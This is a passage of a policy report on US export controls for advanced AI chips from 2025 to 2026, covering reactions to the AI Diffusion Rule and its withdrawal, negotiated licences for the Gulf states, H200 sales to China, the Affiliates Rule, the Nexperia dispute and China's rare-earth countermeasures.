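The European Commission responded on the day of the announcement through its commissioners for technology and trade. *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* said that the United States would itself benefit from selling chips to the whole EU without limits, and called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, used nearly the same words in June 2026, after Anthropic cut off access to two of its models to comply with a US national security order, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026).

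BIS had made ten EU members partners and put the other seventeen in the middle group. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists the seventeen as Greece, Portugal, Austria, Luxembourg and all thirteen countries that have joined the EU since 2004. Members of the parliament complained that the division threatened the single market, where goods are supposed to move freely, and the EU's common approach to AI.

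Under the certificate for partner companies, a German company could not resell its chips to an Austrian one without American permission, and it could not rent them to an Austrian developer for training one of the most advanced models. The division also looks weak as a defence against smuggling, because a lorry can take chips from Germany to Austria without a customs check. BIS would have relied on the German company keeping its promise.

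The rule also raised concerns about publicly funded computing in Europe. Five of the nine supercomputers commissioned by the EU's joint programme were in middle-group countries, and three more were planned there, according to Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025). Greece and Luxembourg were due to host two of the first "AI factories", which would give European companies and researchers access to supercomputers. Holger Hoos, a founder of a European network of AI laboratories, said he could not imagine why Washington would exempt Germany but not Luxembourg. He said Europe could threaten to withhold ASML's lithography machines, but thought this might badly damage or destroy the company.

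The Commission chose to negotiate. Bertuzzi and Pandiello (2025) reported in *EU prepares comments on US export control rules for AI chips* that in February it was collecting comments for a single European response and had asked governments to tell it about their own talks with Washington. It had reason to ask, because a government that won partner status for itself would have had less interest in fighting for the others.

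Poland was already lobbying on its own behalf. Krzysztof Gawkowski, the digital affairs minister, called the decision "incomprehensible" and said that Washington had not consulted or warned his government, according to PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025). He also thought it showed that the Biden administration did not understand how loyal an ally Poland was. According to a Reuters report carried by Froggyweb, his deputy, Dariusz Standerski, later said that the outgoing administration had been unable to give a specific reason for Poland's place in tier two. Standerski added that Gawkowski had raised the matter with Vice-President JD Vance at a summit in Paris.

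PISM estimated that Poland had about 5,000 advanced processors, a tenth of its new allocation, and expected the limits to have little effect in the short term. It was more concerned that Polish companies would later be unable to build leading models, and that the limits would discourage American companies from building data centres in Poland. The national VEU programme partly addressed the first concern, but only for companies that BIS approved.

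Switzerland's economics minister, Guy Parmelin, also complained that it was unclear why the United States had not counted his country among its partners, according to Digitec's *Fewer AI chips for Switzerland*. He told a Swiss newspaper that the federal institutes of technology also produced innovations that Americans needed, and that cutting them off would be an "own goal", Swissinfo reported. The Swiss government later hired Akin Gump, one of Washington's largest lobbying firms, to help with access to chips.

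BIS had answered part of the European case in the rule itself, where it maintained that sending advanced chips anywhere abroad carried some risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer was approved and the country was an ally with strong export controls. That risk explains why BIS might want security conditions in Poland, but not why Poland needed them more than Italy or Spain did.

### India, Israel, the Gulf and South-East Asia

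Outside Europe, the rule affected some countries much more than others. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Vietnam had needed licences for advanced chips since 2023, so only the limits were new to them. India, Israel, Singapore and Malaysia had not needed licences, so both the licence requirement and the limits were new to them.

India's electronics and semiconductor association expected the rule to have little effect before 2027 but warned of delays to data centres with several hundred thousand processors. In late January the Indian government said companies had offered about 18,700 processors for its national AI programme, well within India's allocation. Large private projects would have depended on validated end-user (VEU) status.

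Israel's exclusion surprised many observers because the country cooperates closely with the US armed forces and has Nvidia's largest development centre outside the United States. PISM listed Israel and Switzerland among the omissions that made the selection questionable.

The UAE wanted to become a world centre for AI and needed far more chips than the country allocation would provide. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, its national security adviser, reportedly asked for better access during a visit to Washington in March 2025. Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's deputy prime minister, said in early May that he was discussing both tariffs and access to advanced AI chips with the Trump administration.

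Some of the best evidence in favour of the rule also came from South-East Asia. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million, which had gone to Malaysia and may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, later estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Even the low end of this wide range is more than five times the yearly small-order exemption.

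A licence requirement would have made smuggling harder in these countries by forcing buyers to identify themselves before exporters shipped the chips. The country limits are harder to justify as a measure against smuggling, because a buyer who plans to keep the chips is no more likely to smuggle them if the country has 60,000 rather than 40,000. They make more sense as a way to keep the largest clusters in the United States and partner countries. BIS argued that this would give governments time to study each generation of models and develop safeguards before the technology spread further. The limits also gave companies a reason to accept the security conditions for VEU status, which was the main way around the limits.

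### Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft

The American companies with the most to sell were among the rule's strongest opponents. In a statement on 13 January, Ned Finkle, an Nvidia vice-president, complained that the administration had drafted the rule in secret and would control how American companies designed and sold their products worldwide. eeNews Europe's *Europe joins protests against Biden's AI chip sales restrictions* reported that Nvidia called the rule "sweeping overreach". Finkle also said that it would restrict technology already common in gaming computers, which was misleading because the rule exempted gaming chips except in embargoed countries.

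Oracle, which sells software and cloud computing, had attacked the rule a week earlier, based on drafts. Ken Glueck, an executive vice-president, predicted that it would shrink the world market for American chipmakers by 80% and hand that market to Chinese companies. That figure does not fit the final rule, which set no limit on American buyers at home or on partner companies in partner countries. Most of the world's AI data centres were in the United States and those partner countries.

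The underlying worry that customers would look for other suppliers was more plausible. Muzikarova (2025) argued that Central and Eastern Europeans might turn to China if they could not rely on the United States. Philippe Notton, the chief executive of the French chip designer SiPearl, told Science|Business that the restrictions were "very good news" for European chipmakers because they might persuade governments to invest. But buyers had few alternatives in 2025. Huawei could not make enough processors for its Chinese customers, and Europe had no comparable product. The rule's supporters could therefore argue that the United States had a few years to set conditions before foreign suppliers caught up.

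In February, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported the rule's security standards for chips and models but asked the Trump administration to remove the quotas on middle-group countries. He argued that customers in places such as Poland, India, Israel and the UAE would hesitate to depend on American suppliers if they could not be sure of getting enough computing power later. Foreign governments also objected mostly to the quotas.

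### The withdrawal in May

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule's rescission two days before companies had to comply. The two main reasons given in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) were that the rule would have stifled American innovation with burdensome requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, promised to share American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. BIS did not explain in the announcement how it would distinguish trusted countries from adversaries without the rule's three country groups.

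Kessler told BIS's enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, but the announcement, despite its title, did not repeal it. BIS said it would publish a formal repeal and, later, a replacement. The country groups, allocations and control on model weights remained in the published regulations until BIS formally repealed the rule in November 2026.

In practice, exporters went back to the 2023 requirements. They still needed licences for China, the Gulf states and the other countries on the earlier list, and for Chinese-owned companies anywhere, but they could sell to India, Malaysia or Poland without one. Companies that did so relied on a press release. BIS could not easily have punished them for following it, but a cautious lawyer might have preferred an amended regulation. The worldwide version of the advanced computing FDPR also stayed in the regulations.

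On the same day, BIS issued three pieces of guidance. The first brought Huawei's Ascend processors under the EAR's ban on knowingly dealing in items made or supplied in breach of the regulations. BIS thought Huawei had probably designed the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D with American software, or had them made with American equipment, without the required licences. A data centre in Malaysia or the Gulf that bought them could therefore face US penalties. BIS first announced that using the chips anywhere in the world broke US law, then changed its press release to warn only of "risks". Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) records the updated version on 16 May.

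The warning seems to have had some effect. On 19 May a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would install Huawei's AI servers on a national scale, and her office withdrew the remarks the next day.

BIS's second document warned that a licence might be necessary if a cloud provider let Chinese developers train a model on American chips, knowing that the model would support weapons or military intelligence. The third listed warning signs of diversion, such as a new customer whose data centre lacked the power or cooling for the chips it had ordered. These documents addressed some of the same risks as the AI Diffusion Rule, but they left sellers to judge their customers and did not let BIS examine each large sale in advance.

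Poland's government and Nvidia both welcomed the decision. The Polish embassy thanked the Trump administration, and Gawkowski said that Polish officials had spent months lobbying for the change, according to Polskie Radio. Radosław Sikorski, the foreign minister, was also glad but called the dispute "a storm in a teacup". He said that Poland's quota had been five times what it needed and that its real objection was to the categories, according to PAP's *US to scrap restrictions on advanced chips exports to Poland*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said later in May that the assumptions behind the rule had been fundamentally flawed.

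Supporters of the rule thought BIS had removed a safeguard before it had a replacement. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had asked the administration to keep the country groups, make it easier for trustworthy middle-group countries to obtain more chips, and give BIS more money for enforcement. Senator Elizabeth Warren later complained that the withdrawal left a gap in the foundry rule, which had depended on the AI Diffusion Rule for its licence requirement in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia.

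The withdrawal also gave Washington more leverage in talks with individual governments. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a middle-group country knew how many chips it could expect and what its companies had to do to get more. Without the rule, the Gulf states still needed licences but had no published quota, and the Trump administration could decide what to ask for in return for them. President Trump was in Saudi Arabia on the day of the announcement and went on that week to the UAE, where he agreed to the first such deal.

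## Access by negotiated licence, May 2025 to mid-2026

After the Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, access to advanced chips depended more on what a government or company could negotiate in Washington. The administration dealt with buyers one at a time and sometimes wanted investment or a share of the proceeds in return. Its May 2025 guidance on Huawei's Ascend processors weakened buyers' bargaining position by making the main alternative to American chips legally risky.

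### The Ascend guidance

When the Commerce Department softened its announcement about the Ascend chips, it dropped the phrase "anywhere in the world", as The Japan Times reported, but the legal argument stayed the same. In its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), BIS warned companies in the United States and abroad that using the chips could lead to fines, imprisonment or the loss of export privileges. BIS reasoned as follows:

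1. **The design.** Huawei probably designs its chips with American software. If so, it needs a US licence to send the production files to a factory, even one in China.
2. **The chip.** The factory probably uses equipment based on American technology, so it needs a licence to deliver the finished chips to Huawei.
3. **The customer.** Huawei is on the Entity List, and its part in the transaction can require a licence too.
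4. **Everyone else.** If nobody obtained these licences, the chip is the product of a violation. General Prohibition 10, a section of the EAR, forbids anyone who knows this to buy, use, store, transport, finance or service it.

BIS applied the same reasoning to any other chip above the 3A090 thresholds from a company based in China. It told buyers to ask their suppliers whether the licences existed. Few suppliers could have confirmed that they did, since BIS normally refuses such applications. BIS promised not to punish anyone who obtained a chip solely to analyse it.

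China objected on 19 May that Washington was undermining a tariff truce reached in Geneva earlier that month, according to *The U.S. is targeting Huawei's AI chips* (Lim, 2025). Two days later, its commerce ministry threatened legal action against anyone who carried out the American measures or helped to do so. *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips* (Wang, 2025) quotes the ministry as citing the anti-foreign sanctions law. That law gives officials broad discretion to penalise companies that obey foreign restrictions on China, according to *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). A cloud company with business in both countries could therefore face American penalties for buying Ascend chips or Chinese penalties for refusing them on American instructions.

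It is hard to tell how many sales the guidance prevented. Malaysia withdrew its announcement about Huawei servers, but Huawei told Fortune that it had not sold any Ascend chips there. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, cited the Malaysian announcement as a reason for repealing the AI Diffusion Rule, since countries that could not get enough American chips might turn to Huawei.

### Chips for the Gulf

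On 15 May 2025 Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. G42, an Emirati AI company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon, would build it. American companies would operate data centres there and sell cloud services to the region. OpenAI and Oracle agreed to run the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE. The Emirati government promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE, and to bring its rules on protecting technology closer to American ones.

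According to Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (2026), the preliminary agreement would let the UAE import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. Press reports in 2025 gave a figure of 500,000 a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies.

In Saudi Arabia the main buyer was Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. It planned to run data centres itself and to host American customers. The Saudi government promised to invest $600 billion in the United States and raised the figure to almost $1 trillion in November.

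The chips came slowly, because both countries still needed licences. Microsoft obtained licences in September 2025 for processors equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s, to use in its own Emirati data centres. G42 and Humain had to wait until November. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) compares what they wanted with what they got:

| | G42 (UAE) | Humain (Saudi Arabia) |
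|---|---|---|
| Sought or announced | 100,000 chips a year | 600,000 over three years |
| Licensed in November 2025 | Up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors | Up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors |
| Delivered by July 2026 | A "first batch" of unknown size | At least some, from December 2025 |

G42 may have got less by negotiating than it could have had under the withdrawn formula. If each Blackwell processor has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 36,000, the November licence covered

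35,000 × 36,000 = 1.26 billion TPP.

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a company with national validated end user (VEU) status could have installed chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of up to 1.58 billion in the UAE by the end of 2025. BIS might not have given G42 that status, because US officials worried about its reported ties to Huawei.

The Commerce Department attached what it called "rigorous security and reporting requirements" to the November licences but did not publish the details. It reportedly also held back approvals until the UAE had made progress on its investment pledges. According to Just Security, the State Department had misgivings about sending sensitive technology to the UAE, and members of Congress raised the country's relationship with China.

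War then slowed construction. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iranian drones and missiles hit data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, and Amazon's servers in both countries were still offline in July. The Just Security article estimates that even a six-month delay, somewhat higher building costs and war insurance would make a new data centre less profitable in the UAE than in the United States.

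### A special status for the UAE

In July 2026 BIS removed the licence requirement for the UAE's most important buyers. The rule, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets these organisations receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies as a class.
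- G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries.

Other buyers in the UAE still need licences, but they can apply to join the list. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide on each application, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, which normally help to review export licences, have no stated role. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the change would end the administration's internal arguments over companies like G42. Licences for G42 had been contentious partly because it might serve Chinese customers.

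G42's and Core42's approval expires on 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must become American companies by then or apply again. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become a US company with mostly American owners, which would make the company easier for Washington to supervise. BIS has not explained what counts as a US company for this purpose.

The rule also moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which otherwise consists of NATO members and other close partners, and gave approved buyers easier access to some military and space equipment. Freifeld notes that the UAE is the only member of the group outside the multilateral export control regimes. In December 2024, BIS had cited membership of those regimes as one of its reasons for exempting 33 countries from the chipmaking equipment rule.

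According to a Just Security article, Chinese companies may now find it easier to rent computing power in the UAE, because the limits on remote access were conditions of licences that G42 no longer needs. BIS probably closed part of this gap in November 2026, when it introduced a licence requirement for chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The July approvals do not override restrictions on how buyers use the chips.

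Saudi Arabia did not get the same treatment. Humain nevertheless announced another 84 megawatts of Nvidia computing in October 2026, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). If a 100-megawatt site holds 35,000 processors, as Just Security estimates, the addition would hold about 29,000. The Gulf states also depend heavily on one supplier. Hancock (2026) reports in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* that the upheaval in Nvidia's leadership in November 2026 could complicate their plans.

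### Chips as part of an American package

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exporting America's "full AI technology stack", which includes hardware, models, software and standards, to countries willing to join an American AI alliance. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the plan as combining these exports with stronger enforcement against diversion.

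An executive order in the same month created the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies can propose a package of chips, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications, and name the countries where they want to sell it. If the Commerce Department selects a package, the companies get diplomatic support and priority for government loans and guarantees. They must still obtain any required export licences.

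For a country that needs no licence, the programme's main attraction is finance and technical help. For Saudi Arabia, official backing might also make a licence easier to get. In return, the buyer becomes more dependent on American suppliers, because a whole system is harder to replace than a batch of processors. The programme offers no fixed number of chips, so it does not replace the quotas of the AI Diffusion Rule.

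### Yearly permits for factories in China

Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC had relied on VEU status to supply their factories in China since 2023 and 2024. On 29 August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw this status from Samsung's plant in Xi'an, SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi and a plant in Dalian that SK Hynix had bought from Intel. TSMC said a few days later that its Nanjing factory would lose the status too. All the withdrawals took effect on 31 December.

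BIS called the arrangement a loophole that put American companies at a disadvantage, because no American-owned chip factory in China had the same privilege. It said it would license what the plants needed to keep running but did not intend to approve expansion or technology upgrades. BIS expected about 1,000 more licence applications a year.

This worried the Korean companies because waiting for an individual licence could stop production. South Korea's government told the Commerce Department that the plants mattered to global chip supply and asked it to minimise the disruption. American officials then proposed a yearly approval for each site that would specify equipment and quantities in advance. Korean officials preferred this to individual licences but pointed out that companies cannot easily predict which parts will fail.

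At the end of December the US government approved annual licences for Samsung and SK Hynix for 2026, and TSMC announced one for Nanjing on 1 January. South Korea thus secured another year of normal operation but did not recover the open-ended status it had won in 2023, so the companies would have to apply again for 2027.

The withdrawal came four days after South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, met Trump in Washington. The two governments were still negotiating the details of $350 billion in investment that Seoul had promised in exchange for lower tariffs. There is no public evidence that Washington tied the factory permits to this investment, but annual permits give American officials a regular opportunity to do so, which open-ended status did not.

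### Selling the H200 to China

Trump also negotiated over sales to China itself. In April 2025 his administration required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 there, a processor designed to stay below the 2023 thresholds. Nvidia expected this to cost it $5.5 billion. The administration relented in July, and in August Nvidia and its American competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the sales it allowed to China. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

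On 8 December 2025, Trump offered to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful processor than the H20, in exchange for 25% of the revenue. The H200 has more memory than the H100 and the same total processing performance (TPP), which is nearly seven times that of the H20. BIS wrote the offer into its January 2026 rule on case-by-case review.

An exporter must show that its sales to China will not exceed half of its American sales of the same product. BIS described this cap in terms of units in its introduction to the rule but in terms of total TPP in the regulation itself. For a single model with fixed performance the result is the same. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s for use in the United States, it could export 500,000 to China:

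1,000,000 × 15,832 × 50% = 500,000 × 15,832.

The calculation counts American sales since the product's launch, so the cap is generous for a processor that has been on the market for years. A chip made only for China would have no American sales and so no allowance.

The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from products for American users. It must describe the Chinese customer's security and list the customer's intended remote users from China and several other countries. If the customer rents out the chips, it may not pass on the weights of models trained on them to undisclosed users without permission from BIS. For H200 buyers, this condition revives part of the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights.

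### Why the chips go through the United States

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States and export them to China from there, because the January rule kept the presumption of denial for shipments from other countries. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment on US soil to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter has stated.

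The detour also lets the government collect its money through an import tariff. A direct charge on exports would have been legally risky, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 Act forbids fees for licence applications. Trump imposed the 25% tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows restrictions on imports that threaten national security.

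The tariff covers two narrow bands of performance:

| TPP | Memory bandwidth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second | Nvidia H200 |
| 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 gigabytes per second | AMD MI325X |

Chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and most other domestic uses are exempt from the tariff, so it falls mainly on chips bound for China, as Pillsbury points out. Importers can usually get a refund of duty, known as drawback, when they re-export goods, but the proclamation rules this out. Pillsbury thinks importers might still avoid the tariff through a different procedure for goods that enter temporarily for testing.

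The payment is less than a quarter of Nvidia's Chinese revenue because customs applies the 25% tariff to the chips' import value. If Nvidia declared $20,000 for a chip and sold it for $27,000, the government would receive $5,000, or about 19% of the sale price.

In the H200 rule, BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, might get a licence for a data centre in China but would normally be refused one for the same chips in Malaysia. An ordinary control on exports to China would do the reverse. The rule may appeal to officials who want to know which customers have the chips and where, but it also puts computing power inside China, where American officials are least able to inspect it.

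### Chinese approval and the end of shipments

In spring 2026, American officials insisted that Chinese buyers use their H200s only in China, while Beijing told technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their overseas operations. Tom's Hardware reported that this led to a stalemate at customs and that no H200s had been shipped, despite the licences and orders.

Beijing relaxed its position in July, when it reportedly prepared to allow limited purchases. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to ease a temporary shortage of AI training chips while still pursuing self-sufficiency. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

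By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 of the processors (Reuters, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). James (*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026) reported that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000, but that most of these had to stay outside mainland China. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the American condition unless the chips went to Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China.

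Sales grew quickly and then stopped. In its third quarter, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed processors from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. At an assumed price of $27,000 each, that would be about 90,000 processors. On 17 November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company's forecast included no more such sales. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that shipments had ended. Washington had set the terms for the sales, but they also needed Beijing's consent.

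### Statecraft or favour

The deals can be defended as flexible statecraft, because a published quota leaves the American government nothing more to offer once a country has qualified. By negotiating, the administration obtained promises of investment from the Gulf states and a promise that G42 would become American. BIS also cited the UAE's help in the war against Iran as a reason for the country's new status, and a formula based on computing power could not have accounted for that help. The annual licences for Korean factories let BIS restrict upgrades without closing plants that supply the world with memory.

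The security gains are less convincing. BIS has published no conditions for G42 as detailed as those the AI Diffusion Rule set for approved data-centre companies. The negotiations mainly added money and political alignment, and the investment pledges are difficult to assess because companies might have made some of the same investments anyway. An article in Just Security argues that the United States gave up control over computing power for little in return, and it identifies no new Emirati concession on relations with China or Russia.

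The other reading is that access now depends on favour. Critics point to the business dealings between Trump's family and Sheikh Tahnoon. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee reported in June 2026 that a company associated with him had bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency firm, four days before the president's inauguration. The family's companies reportedly received at least $187 million up front. MGX, an Emirati investment company that Tahnoon controls, later used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

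In the July 2026 rule, BIS said it intended to review MGX's chip applications "favorably" but gave no reason for singling out the company. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the decision corrupt and asked the commerce secretary to testify. CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) noted that nothing in the rule showed that the dealings had influenced it. G42's licensing is also weak evidence of a simple exchange, since the company waited ten months after the World Liberty purchase for its first licence under Trump and then received far fewer chips than it wanted.

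Even without corruption, a system of negotiated licences rewards buyers with good connections in Washington. Emirati companies that want to join the licence-free list face a "case-by-case assessment" of American security and foreign policy interests, and BIS has not published a standard for passing it. Miller & Chevalier's lawyers saw a wider shift in this period towards using export controls as a tool of foreign policy, while BIS processed licence applications more slowly.

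Access looks more like a favour in the UAE's case than in South Korea's. BIS announced its policy for the Korean plants in advance and broadly followed it. It gave the UAE a status that neither Israel nor Saudi Arabia has, and named one company for special treatment without explanation. Israel and Saudi Arabia now have good reason to ask for the same terms. The UAE has reason to worry about keeping them, because BIS made the change without public consultation and a future administration could reverse it in the same way.

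## The Affiliates Rule and China's countermeasures, September 2025 to November 2026

In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to companies it had never named, probably several thousand. Ten days later China announced export controls that used much the same methods as the American ones. Each government then suspended its new rules in return for the other doing the same.

The US Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September and appeared in the Federal Register (2025) the next day. It treats a foreign company as listed if parties on the Entity List own 50% or more of it, individually or together. Before then, a listing covered a company's branches but not its separate subsidiaries, which BIS had to list one by one. BIS argued that listed companies could evade the controls by setting up new firms abroad. It took the 50% test from the US Treasury's sanctions rules and also applied it to companies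 owned by listed military end users and certain sanctioned parties.

The rule made less difference to AI chips than to other goods, because BIS already required a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent. It mattered more for spare parts, ordinary chips and chipmaking tools, and for joint ventures partly owned by a listed company.

### Who counts as listed

Suppose a Malaysian family owns half of a circuit-board maker and appoints its managers. Two listed Chinese companies that have nothing to do with each other own the rest:

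35% + 15% = 50%.

The Malaysian company now counts as listed, although neither Chinese shareholder can control it. If BIS applies different terms to the two shareholders, the company is subject to the stricter terms, even if those are the terms for the shareholder with 15%.

If a single listed company owns 49% of a Thai competitor and thousands of small investors own the rest, the rule does not cover the Thai company, even if the listed company chooses its board and runs the business. BIS confirmed in its published answers to exporters that control without 50% ownership is not enough, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*. But BIS treats a large minority stake or a shared director as a warning sign, so a seller has to check that the goods will not end up with the listed owner.

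The rule also applies through chains of ownership. If the Malaysian company owns half of a subsidiary, the subsidiary counts as listed too, although the Chinese shareholders' combined economic interest in it is only 50% × 50% = 25%. A wholly owned subsidiary of the Thai company is not covered, although the Chinese interest in it is 49%. A test based on control would avoid this result, but sellers would find it harder to apply.

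BIS extended the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) in the same way. If listed parties together own at least half of a company, and one of them has a footnote 1 or 4 designation, that footnote's version of the FDPR applies to the whole company. For example, if a party with the footnote owned 1% of a company and another listed party owned 49%, the 1% stake could mean that a Taiwanese component supplied to the company needed an American licence.

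Sellers had to find out for themselves who owned their buyers, because the government's screening list no longer named every restricted company. BIS could penalise a seller even if it had not known about a buyer's owners. A seller that could not establish the ownership percentage had to resolve the doubt, find an applicable exception or apply for a licence. BIS said that companies already did this work to comply with Treasury sanctions and could buy ownership data from specialist firms. That is reasonable for a large bank or an American exporter, but less so for a small Asian distributor with no previous reason to study Treasury rules.

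BIS expected the change to the Entity List to produce 170 more licence applications a year, compared with the 1,000 it had forecast for the Korean factories in China. The low figure makes sense only if BIS assumed that most sellers would stop selling to affected customers instead of applying for licences.

### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company, makes simple chips that switch and regulate current. They cost a few cents each, and a car contains hundreds of them. BIS had put Nexperia's owner, the Chinese electronics company Wingtech, on the Entity List in December 2024. As a wholly owned subsidiary, Nexperia came under the Affiliates Rule the day the rule took effect, although a temporary licence allowed certain transactions with such affiliates until 28 November.

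On 30 September the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act to take the power to block or reverse Nexperia's major decisions. No minister had applied the 1952 law to a company in this way before. A week later, at the request of Nexperia's own managers, the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspended Zhang Xuezheng, Nexperia's chief executive and Wingtech's founder. It also placed almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent management.

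The court's ruling revealed that in June American officials had discussed the coming ownership rule with the Dutch foreign ministry and said that Zhang would almost certainly have to go if Nexperia wanted an exemption. Wingtech called the intervention political. Karremans denied acting under American pressure and said he had evidence that Zhang was moving money, technology and production out of Europe. The managers had separate complaints, including that Zhang had made Nexperia order far more silicon wafers than it needed from another company he owned.

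American pressure probably explains the timing of the Dutch intervention better than its grounds. The Dutch government knew that Nexperia could lose its American supplies if Zhang stayed, and it acted one day after the Affiliates Rule took effect. But the managers' complaints would have given the court reason to intervene even without the rule.

China responded on 4 October by banning Nexperia's Chinese subsidiary and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished chips. The ban was effective because Nexperia made most of its wafers in Germany and Britain but sent them to Dongguan, in southern China, for cutting, packaging and testing. About 70% of its shipments had come from the Dongguan plant, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. China did not need an extraterritorial rule to block these exports because the chips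 were already on its territory.

Carmakers soon ran short of the chips. Other companies make similar ones, but a carmaker has to test and approve a replacement before using it. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada. In November it estimated that the shortage would reduce its annual operating profit by 150 billion yen, almost $1 billion. Bosch shortened working hours at some factories, and Volkswagen warned that it might have to stop production lines.

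The dispute also split Nexperia. The Chinese subsidiary told its staff to ignore instructions from the Netherlands, and in late October the Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, citing unpaid bills. China began to exempt exports for civilian use after Trump and Xi Jinping met on 30 October, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. But the court's measures stayed in place, and in February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation of the company.

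The Chinese business has since found other wafers. *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily, quotes the business's top executive as saying that it reached mass production on 12-inch wafers less than eleven months after the cutoff. The Dutch company is seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants for allegedly building a rival supply chain, according to *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026).

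In November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber placed further restrictions on Wingtech's dealings with Nexperia, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. The court-appointed officials overseeing Nexperia are looking for investors to take a majority or minority stake. Wingtech says the officials proposed separating the Chinese operations from the rest of the company, but the officials deny this, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Stefan Tilger, the interim chief executive, thinks Nexperia could still reunite with its Chinese operations, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026).

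A sale could also settle Nexperia's status under American law. If the Affiliates Rule returns while Wingtech still owns the company, Nexperia will again count as listed. A sale would prevent this if it cut Wingtech's stake below 50% and other listed parties didn't own enough to bring the total back to that level.

### China's rare-earth rules

On 9 October 2025 China announced its own controls on foreign-made goods. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which make magnets stronger or keep them working at high temperatures. Car motors, missiles and chipmaking machines use such magnets. China refines about 90% of the world's supply, and since April 2025 it had required licences to export seven of the metals.

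Most of the October measures were ordinary export controls. They added five more rare earths to the list, along with processing equipment, industrial diamonds and some battery materials. Announcement No. 61 went further and required foreign companies to get a licence from China's commerce ministry before exporting certain goods from one foreign country to another. It covered three situations:

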